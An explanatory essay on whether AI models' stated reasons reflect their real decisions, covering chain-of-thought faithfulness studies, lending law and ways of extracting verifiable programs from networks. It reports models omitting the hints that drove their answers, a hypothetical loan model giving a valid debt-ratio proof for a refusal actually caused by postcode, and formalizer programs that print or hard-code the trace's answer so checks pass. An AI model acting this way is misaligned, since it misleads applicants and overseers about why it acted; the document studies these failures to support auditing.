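A letter can accurately report a verified verdict and still give an applicant reasons that had no effect on the decision. This matters more for loans than for benefits, because a bank usually has more discretion than a benefits agency.

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on loans. Under the bank's policy, it may refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income:

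∀x: debt(x) > 0.4 × income(x) → MayRefuse(x)

Dana earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,290 towards her debts. The bank may refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, which for Dana is €1,200. The model refuses her and supplies this argument as a proof. A solver accepts the proof, her payslips and bank statements support the premises, and the formulas match the words. But the model refused Dana because of her postcode. If she had lived across the river with the same income and debts, it would have approved the loan.

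The proof shows that the policy permits this refusal, which protects Dana from a miscalculation or an invented rule. But she can't tell from it how the model treats similar applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply with debt payments between 40% and 45% of income, 500 from each side of the river. The model refuses 450 (90%) from Dana's side and 50 (10%) from the other, and all 500 refusals come with a valid proof.

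The postcode can have this effect because the policy uses the word "may". If the bank had to refuse everyone above 40% and lend to everyone else, and required a proof for approvals too, the model could not have approved the 450 people across the river. A proof that a decision was permitted reveals less about why the model made it when the rules leave more choice.

### What models leave out of their reasons

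Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons include the real cause of its answer by asking a question with and without an addition that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes more often than chance would explain, the addition is responsible, and the researchers can check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed prompts to favor particular answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. These changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 sets of reasoning problems. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

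Another of their experiments is closer to Dana's case. Models read an ambiguous story about two people from different social groups and had to say which of them had done something wrong. One version of the story included weak evidence against one person, and a second version turned the same evidence against the other. A model that relied on the evidence would switch its answer. The models often gave the stereotyped answer both times, citing the evidence when it supported that answer and dismissing it when it didn't.

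Those models wrote short explanations and had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that did have such training, using six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They counted only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

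More recent models vary widely in faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. These percentages are hard to compare with Chen and Benton's because the result depends on what counts as mentioning a hint and on whether one looks at the chain of thought or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in acknowledging a hint. A bank that sends applicants only the final answer could therefore omit an influence that the chain of thought reveals.

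Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without them. It tested models on thousands of pairs of questions such as "Is river X longer than river Y?" and "Is river Y longer than river X?", where the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Some models repeatedly gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a preference for "yes" or "no" came before the argument. This happened for 13% of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

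The low figure is encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions. A model that always disfavours Dana's side of the river never contradicts itself.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model might mention every influence and still write reasoning that makes no difference to its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the reasoning instead of the question. The researchers cut chains of reasoning off partway, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and then asked for the answer. Cutting the chain changed the answer 44% of the time on average on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model evidently needed much of its reasoning for algebra and little of it for facts it could recall.

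The last steps in a chain of reasoning may affect the answer least. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment in which corrupting a step had no effect on the answer once the chain was 70% to 85% complete. It also cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, makes a good case that results like these make stated reasoning look less informative than it is. Chen and Benton's hints were so simple that a model could use them without any written reasoning. When METR's researchers made the hints hard enough that the model had to work them out, the working almost always appeared in its chain of thought. This is reassuring about complicated schemes, which a model may be unable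 to carry out without writing them down, but less reassuring about Dana's case, because a model can favour one postcode over another without any written steps.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict that model's decisions in related cases. Across 18 leading models, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's unaided accuracy and perfect prediction, but 5% to 15% of them were badly misleading. The explanations were therefore informative on average, but a loan applicant receives only one and can't tell whether it is misleading.

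Outsiders have to run such comparisons because the companies' own figures can't be used to make them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

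### Solving the problem before writing the program

Formalisation seems to avoid the problem of unreliable explanations if the model only translates the problem and a program computes the answer, because the program's calculation then causes the answer. But a program can also print an answer without computing it, as DeepSeek-R1's trip-planning program did with an itinerary in the earlier experiments by Amonkar's group.

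Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how common this is. They told three reasoning models to write a program that would solve each problem, instead of solving it directly. The problems involved scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends around a city, logic puzzles and rearranging blocks. The models wrote either ordinary Python, which required them to design the search for a solution, or a declarative language, which required them only to state the constraints. The declarative language was PDDL, a planning language, for the block problems and Z3 code for the rest.

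Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. If the model writes that each person needs a variable with a value from 1 to 3, that counted as translating, while "put Cy in chair 3, then Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2" counted as solving. A separate language model labelled each paragraph. A person labelled 110 of the paragraphs without seeing its labels and agreed with it on 103.

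Across 2,000 attempts, the models did some of the solving in 85% of their reasoning traces and reached a complete answer in 77%, although the program was supposed to do this work. This solving used 24% of all reasoning tokens, and the amount grew with difficulty. On the visits problems, it rose from an average of 3,873 tokens per trace in the smallest third of problems to 10,971 in the largest third.

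Most of the time the solving was merely wasteful, because the program searched for the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took over something from the answer in the trace, and they did so in three ways:

| What the program did | Number of programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the trace's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computed an answer, with some of the trace's choices fixed in the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
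| Searched in a way that favoured the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | about 27 of 84 |

The right-hand column covers only cases in which the researchers could extract the trace's answer and check it. The first row shows zero because those programs printed wrong answers. The cases with a correct trace matter more for checking. All 26 answers printed from a correct trace passed the test of the program's output, which can't distinguish them from answers that a program computed. An office might therefore believe that a solver had established these answers when it hadn't.

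GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 40 of the 47 cases of printing, all in Python and all for the visits problems. The rate of 47 in 1,791 is therefore a poor guide to how often another model would print on another task.

Even independent programs often shared the trace's errors. Of the 84 written after a wrong answer in the trace, 37 gave the same wrong answer. A single misreading of the problem may have affected both the model's reasoning and its program.

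When the results for the two models that used both languages are pooled, Python led to more solving in the trace than the declarative language on all four kinds of problem. The gap was largest for the visits problems, where a Python programmer, unlike a Z3 programmer, has to work out how to search through possible orders of friends. It was also large for the blocks problems, though the PDDL prompt included a reference file that may have helped. This is some evidence for giving a model a language in which it can state rules but can't easily print an answer.

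Solving the problem in the trace had no detectable effect on accuracy. When Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, spending another ten percentage points of the trace on solving was associated with a change of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a correct program, well within the margin of error. All three models were open-weight. The companies behind Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini provide at most a summary of the reasoning, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the measurement on their models.

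### Ways to stop it

Amonkar's team tried three ways of discouraging the models from solving the problems themselves. The simplest, a warning in the prompt, cut the share of the trace spent on solving by about a quarter and reduced GPT-OSS's printed itineraries from 40 to 1 or none, depending on the wording. But in the same set of problems, the number of programs that hard-coded part of the answer rose from 11 to 15 with one warning and fell to 7 with the other. With the first warning, some of the behaviour seems to have moved to a form that is harder to spot.

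Giving the model five problems at once reduced solving by 62%, but it reduced the rest of the reasoning almost as much and lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers gave the model placeholders such as Person1, T1 for a time and D1 for a duration, and the program received the real values only when it ran. Without the times when people were free, the model could hardly find a meeting time in its reasoning. The tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78, and the share of traces with any solving fell from 94% to 15%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance, but hiding the values clearly did no serious harm. The researchers tested this on two models and two kinds of problem, and chose the problems because their values separate cleanly from their structure. Hiding the values also made Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning 54%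 longer, partly because the model prepared for values it couldn't see.

A bank can use the same idea by having the model write the lending rules before the model receives any applications. The finished rules can't contain an exception for Dana, because nobody had mentioned her to the model. Offices that encode a statute once and apply it to everyone already work this way.

### Letting the program decide

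The bank can go further and make the program's output final. The model reads Dana's file and enters her income and debts, the program applies the policy, and the bank sends the result even if the model would have recommended otherwise. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed this division between model and solver in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The program accurately shows how the solver got from the formal version of the question to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did.

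The bank's first obstacle is the word "may", because a program can't derive a decision from a rule that permits both outcomes. The bank has to replace the discretion with a definite rule, such as refusing everyone above 40%. Some lenders won't want to do that, because they would lose the freedom to help a borderline applicant who has a good explanation.

The postcode can also affect which facts the model reports. Suppose Dana regularly earns another €400 a month in overtime. If the model counts it, her income is €3,400, 40% of that is €1,360, and the policy no longer lets the bank refuse her. Either reading of "income" might be defensible, so the model could count overtime for people across the river and ignore it for Dana. The program would still apply the same rule to everyone, and every proof would be valid. The bank can reduce this risk by defining income precisely and removing the postcode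 before the model reads the file, though the name of a school or an employer may still reveal where Dana lives.

The people who choose the rules can introduce a bias too. If the bank refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and tenancies on Dana's side of the river are short, the refusals will still fall mainly on applicants from her side. In this case the program does make the decision, and the stated reason is the real one. Somebody can detect the imbalance only by comparing applicants from the two sides of the river.

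### Changing one fact at a time

If a model keeps the final say, an auditor can test its stated reason by changing the file and running the model again. The auditor has to look at the model's own recommendation, before the proof check blocks refusals that the policy doesn't allow. The two possible reasons for Dana's refusal predict different results:

| Dana's file | If the debts are the reason | If the postcode is the reason |
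|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refused | Refused |
| Debt payments cut to €900 | Approved | Refused |
| Postcode changed | Refused | Approved |

Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The test reveals only the influences that somebody has tried changing, so the auditor must think of testing the postcode.

Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the model refuses anyone who lives on Dana's side of the river and also anyone who pays more than 42% of income towards debts. Dana meets both conditions, so she is still refused if only her postcode changes or only her debts are cut. The decision changes only when both facts change, which shows that each condition was enough for a refusal. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 facts with two possible values each give more than a million versions of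 the file.

An auditor can learn more by running the test on many applicants. Some people across the river will pay between 40% and 42%, and moving them on paper to Dana's side would turn an approval into a refusal. Researchers also look for causes inside the network, which requires access to the model's internals.

### What the law asks for

United States law requires lenders to give the real reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system must name every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying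 a loan. The lender needn't explain how the factor counted against the applicant.

An American lender in the position of Dana's bank would therefore break the rule by citing only her debts, even with a proof that those debts permitted the refusal. The notice would have to give the location of her home as a reason.

The commentary also suggests a way for lenders that use a scoring system to select the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 60 points for debts and 50 for address, and Dana got 45 and 10, her shortfalls are 15 and 40, so address comes first. A language model that reads a file and writes "refuse" assigns no points, so the lender would need another way to find out which factors mattered. The experiments on faithfulness are legally relevant here,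 because a lender that copies the model's explanation into the notice has little basis for believing that it names the factors actually considered.

In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance on this subject in a circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Withdrawn Guidance* (CFPB) lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation or the commentary, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

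Whether a lender may use the postcode at all is a separate legal question, and the answer has become less favourable to applicants. Until 21 July 2026, when a new CFPB rule took effect, Regulation B referred to liability for "disparate impact", which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, such as people of one race. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) explains that the CFPB asserts in the rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't include such liability. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the courts will agree.

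The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that, under the EU's data protection law, people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

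A solver's proof would therefore not satisfy the Court by itself. Most customers would find it hard to read, and in Dana's case it would describe a principle the model hadn't applied. The table of altered files comes much closer to what the Court described, provided the bank ran the tests and included the postcode.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Anyone who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system"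 and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main rules on the high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rules for classifying them, to 2 December 2027. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk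 systems, and a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The amended Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply, so an office that already uses a model to decide on benefits could try to rely on this delay if an applicant like Charlie asked for an explanation.

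## Can a network's own computation be turned into a program or a proof?

An auditor who edits Dana's file and reruns the model finds only the influences someone thought to test. Yet anyone with the model's files can see the full calculation. A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this layer by layer. The weights therefore describe exactly how the network decides, but nobody can make sense of a description made of millions or billions of numbers.

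Researchers have tried three approaches to this problem. Some replace the network with a short program that behaves like it, some try to recover a program from its weights, and others leave the network unchanged and prove a particular statement about it. None of these approaches relies on a model's written explanations of its own decisions, which can leave out what influenced them.

### Training a program to imitate a network

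Most of the work on replacing networks concerns policies, the rules by which a controller picks its next action from its sensor readings. A network can learn a policy by reinforcement learning, but the result is hard to read or verify. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for policies written in a small programming language instead, and tested them on a simulated racing car. A slight change to a program can make its driving much better or much worse, which makes a direct search difficult, so they used a network as a teacher:

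1. Train a network to drive, and record its actions on one lap.
2. Find a simple program that imitates those actions.
3. Let the program drive a lap. For the situations it gets into, record what the network would have done.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and keep the one whose actions come closest to the network's on the whole record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the driving stops improving.

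Step 3 matters because an imperfect program gets into situations the network never gets into, such as heading for a wall. The researchers also restricted the search to a template familiar to engineers, with a few standard controllers and conditions for switching between them. Twelve hours of searching without the template produced no program that could complete the race. Searching without the network produced a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one.

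One of the resulting programs controls acceleration and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40, on the simulator's own scale. The command it sends is

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five such gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

Verma's team proved that this program accelerates the car smoothly. If the changes between recent engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, two consecutive commands differ by less than 0.49. A reader can confirm this by hand. Even if the target switches, the three terms can change by at most about 0.18, 0.002 and 0.29, which add up to about 0.48. The team knew of no verifier that could have handled the network in a reasonable time, since its three largest layers had 600 units each. The proof covers only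 smoothness, so it doesn't rule out a crash.

The program was also slower than its teacher network, with laps that took 13% longer on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. But it seemed to generalize better, since it finished on all four tracks that neither had seen in training, while the network crashed on every one.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program had transferred to new tracks because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a smaller reward for speed. Of the 13 that learned to complete the easier training track, 76% also completed one of the two new tracks paired with it, and 69% completed the other. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its new tracks. The other 28 of the 45 networks never learned to complete their own training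 track, but those that did show that a network can transfer as well as a program. The stronger argument for a program is therefore that people can inspect it and prove things about it.

### VIPER and its decision trees

A decision tree is an even simpler kind of program. It asks a series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a network. Like Verma's method, it lets the student play, records what the teacher would have done, and trains the student again on the growing record. It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly:

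weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the expected loss of reward from taking the worst possible action. In the Atari video game Pong, most moves hardly matter while the ball is far away, but a wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes (questions and actions) played Pong perfectly, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

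Bastani and colleagues prove that, for a closely related method, the student's total reward over T steps falls short of the network's by at most roughly T times the average weighted training loss. The theorem requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover VIPER's own trees, which they had to test in play.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Reward lost | What they proved |
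|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | None | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a simplified model of the physics |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | None | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | None | How much the inputs can change in five situations before the action changes |
| Running with a simulated robot | 9,757 | 4% | No proof |

In the toy version of Pong, an attempted proof exposed a failure that testing had missed. The tree had a perfect score in play, but a game can begin with the ball in infinitely many positions. Bastani's team set out to prove that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within 40 steps. Repeating the argument would show that the player never loses. They wrote the game and the tree as formulas and ran the refutation test in Z3, which found a counterexample. When the ball started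 near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 confirmed each repaired version in under five seconds.

The original network had handled that ball correctly, but nobody could say whether it would miss others. The proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network. If Dana's bank trained a tree to imitate its model, the tree would reliably explain her refusal only if the bank used the tree to make the decision. A tree that received her postcode might well copy the model's bias, but an auditor could then find the test on her postcode in the tree.

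The bank would still face two difficulties. First, someone would have to turn Dana's file into numbers before a tree could use it. VIPER's Pong tree likewise took seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, although its teacher worked from images. Second, the tree may be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't follow the calculations in VIPER's deep trees, even though a program can always list the rules that led to an action.

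### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write a policy directly as code, without a trained network to imitate. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to games with several players. Earlier methods repeatedly trained a new network to play well against the existing strategies, whereas this method has a language model write the new strategy as a readable program. Hennes and colleagues report performance competitive with the baselines. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes similar work in which models write programs that control robots or play repeated games.

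Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its constants. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), earlier systems left the model to guess numbers such as the 48.79 in the racing program, which often gave poor results. In the paper's method, the model writes the controller and a numerical search tunes the constants.

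Even a short program can be hard to understand. A factory-scheduling rule in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) adds up five weighted measurements and, if the total is positive, gives priority to the job with the most work left. The weight on available operations is +1.20 and the weight on variation in operation times is −1.84, so the program tends to avoid this choice when times vary widely. A language model can explain such a rule in words, and the paper suggests checking that the explanation mentions only quantities in the program and gets the sign of each weight right.

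The language also limits what the policy can do. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, training may produce a readable program that performs worse.

These newer papers focus mainly on readable code and good performance. VIPER's 769-node Pong player is still the largest policy described here with any formal guarantee, and that guarantee covers five situations. The largest tree overall, with 9,757 nodes, has no formal guarantee.

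### Recovering a program from the weights

A tree can imitate a network's behaviour while working in a completely different way. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to extract the method that the network itself had learned. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running internal state. Their system, MIPS, has four stages:

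1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights without making it less accurate.
3. Sort its internal states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the simplest formulas that reproduce every change of state and every output, and write them as a Python program.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Across 10,000 examples, its internal states fell into four clusters, corresponding to the four combinations of an output digit and a carried digit. The extracted program uses the method taught in schools. At each position, it looks at three bits, the two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. Michaud's team then used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

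MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of the same tasks, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The comparison is old, and current language models would do far better. MIPS contributes a way to find out what a network has learned. A small network could learn each of the 62 tasks perfectly, with an internal state of at most 81 numbers. Some failures came from noise in the states. On other tasks, such as finding the most common digit so far, MIPS failed because the network stored a continuous quantity that didn't fall into clusters.

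### A programming language for transformers

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer, which processes all the items in a text together. Its attention heads let each position collect information from earlier positions, and other layers then process each position separately. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match these steps. "Select" chooses which positions to look at, "aggregate" averages the values there, and an elementwise operation computes a value at each position separately.

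A program for finding the most frequent letter in a string, for example, only needs to average the letters seen so far. For "abaa", the average is three quarters "a" and one quarter "b", so the answer is "a".

Translating a RASP program into a transformer is easier than the reverse, and a compiler already exists for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections, of 121 and 86 RASP programs, that researchers can use to test interpretation methods on networks whose programs they know. But a compiled network is much tidier than one that has learned from examples. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes another approach, which restricts a transformer's design and training so that the trained model can be converted into a program.

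In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate a whole, ordinarily trained transformer into their own dialect of RASP. They prove that the translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly, provided that layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network, can be replaced by a simpler linear operation. But the program grows exponentially with the size of the network, because it has a separate variable for each path that information can take.

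The second stage makes the program readable by removing parts that have little effect on the output and replacing tables of learned numbers with standard operations, such as checking whether two letters are the same. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer network gave a 56-line program and a four-layer network gave a program of 16,201,616 lines. The second stage reduced both to the same kind of three-line program.

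Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program gives the network's answer on at least 90% of test inputs. They trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested whether they could handle up to 150. The results depended strongly on this ability:

| Tasks | Could handle longer inputs | Successfully decompiled | Could not | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
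| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits the conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. It also suggests that a short program may explain a network that has learned a general method, but that there may be no such program for a network that relies on many special cases.

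A user still has to choose between an exact program and a readable one. The 16-million-line translation matches the network, but a person can't learn anything from reading it. The three-line version is clear, but it was checked only with random tests and could pass while differing from the network on one input in ten. If a bank explained its refusals with a program that matched its model 90% of the time, up to a tenth of applicants could receive the wrong explanation.

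The largest networks in these experiments were four-layer GPT-2-style transformers, each trained on a single artificial task. Huang's team think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program. But they think it might contain short programs for particular jobs, since researchers have found a mechanism in real language models equivalent to the team's extracted program for copying.

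### Which inputs settle the answer?

A proof can also concern the original network, without turning it into anything else. One useful thing to prove is that certain inputs were enough to settle a decision. A set of inputs is a sufficient reason if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same output, whatever the other inputs are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no input can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for input x and network f when

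for every x′ that agrees with x on S: f(x′) = f(x).

Suppose a lender approves an application if income is at least €30,000 and there is either no past default or a guarantor:

income ≥ 30 ∧ (no default ∨ guarantor)

An applicant earns €40,000, has never defaulted and has a guarantor. All three facts together are sufficient, but the set isn't minimal. Income alone is too little, because an applicant with the same income, a default and no guarantor would be refused. A clean record and a guarantor aren't enough without the income. That leaves two minimal reasons:

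- income and no past default
- income and a guarantor

Neither reason is more correct than the other. Here they are the same size, but minimal reasons can differ in size. If a lender approves anyone who owns a house or has both a job and a guarantor, an applicant with all three has one minimal reason with one fact (the house) and another with two (the job and the guarantor). Researchers call the smallest reason a *minimum* reason, and it is usually harder to find.

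Minimal reasons can reveal causes that an auditor would miss by changing one fact at a time. If Dana's postcode is enough for a refusal, and her income and debt payments together are also enough, the refusal has two minimal reasons. A program that returns only one might return the income and debt payments, and the bank could then give Dana a valid proof that leaves out her postcode. An auditor should therefore ask for every minimal reason, or ask whether the postcode is sufficient by itself.

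To find a minimal reason, a program can start with all the inputs fixed and try to free them one at a time. After freeing an input, it uses a verifier to check whether any combination of values for the freed inputs would change the output. If so, it fixes that input again. In the lending example, freeing the default record first leads to "income and a guarantor", while freeing the guarantor first leads to the other reason. An image has thousands of inputs, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that this method takes many calls to the verifier, each of which can be slow for a large network.

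It would be quicker to free inputs in groups, but testing them separately first isn't enough. In the lending example, the default record can change safely if the guarantor stays, and the guarantor can go if the record stays clean. If both change, the lender refuses the application. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this problem by calculating how much a whole group could change the result. For every rival answer i, they require

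bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0,

where bᵢ is an upper estimate of the rival's lead before any change, cᵢⱼ is the most that changing input j could add to it, and the sum covers the freed inputs. If a rival is 10 points behind and three inputs could add 4, 5 and 3 points, the program can free the first two together but not all three. The estimates err on the safe side, so the guarantee holds for the real network, but the method may keep some inputs that it could have freed.

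Boumazouza's team used this method to produce what they describe as the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Exact methods are impractical for a network of that size. The ResNet is the largest system named here for which sufficient reasons have been produced, but it is still far smaller than a leading language model.

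Researchers also usually guarantee the decision only when the other inputs stay within a small range around their actual values. If the applicant's income of €40,000 can vary by only €5,000, it never falls below the limit, so neither reason needs to include income. "No past default" then becomes a sufficient reason by itself. That is true within this range but would badly mislead an applicant with an income of €25,000.

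### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A sufficient reason concerns one decision, but developers often want to know how a network performs over all possible inputs. They could prove its performance by running it on every input, but that is feasible only for very small problems. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether understanding how a network works could shorten the proof.

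Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. All the networks learned much the same method. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number that receives the most attention.

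Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy. A computer then performs that calculation on the weights of a particular network. The explanation only guides the choice of calculation, so a mistake in it can lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees but can't make the guarantee false.

One of the calculations relies on how attention averages information. For example, the input 5, 9, 40, 12 contains a 5 and a 9 besides its largest number, 40, and its last number, 12. If the network gives the right answer on every input that mixes 40 and 12 with only 5s, or with only 9s, it must also be right when both appear. The computer therefore only needs to consider combinations of up to three different numbers. Going below three requires more knowledge of the mechanism and further approximations.

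| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking all the triples | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues devised, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

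Better use of structure can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Finding the lowest values of f and g separately takes less computation, but these may occur at different values of y, so their sum can be far below the true minimum. If g depends mostly on y, moving the part that depends only on y into f removes most of this gap. This adjustment alone raised the third proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

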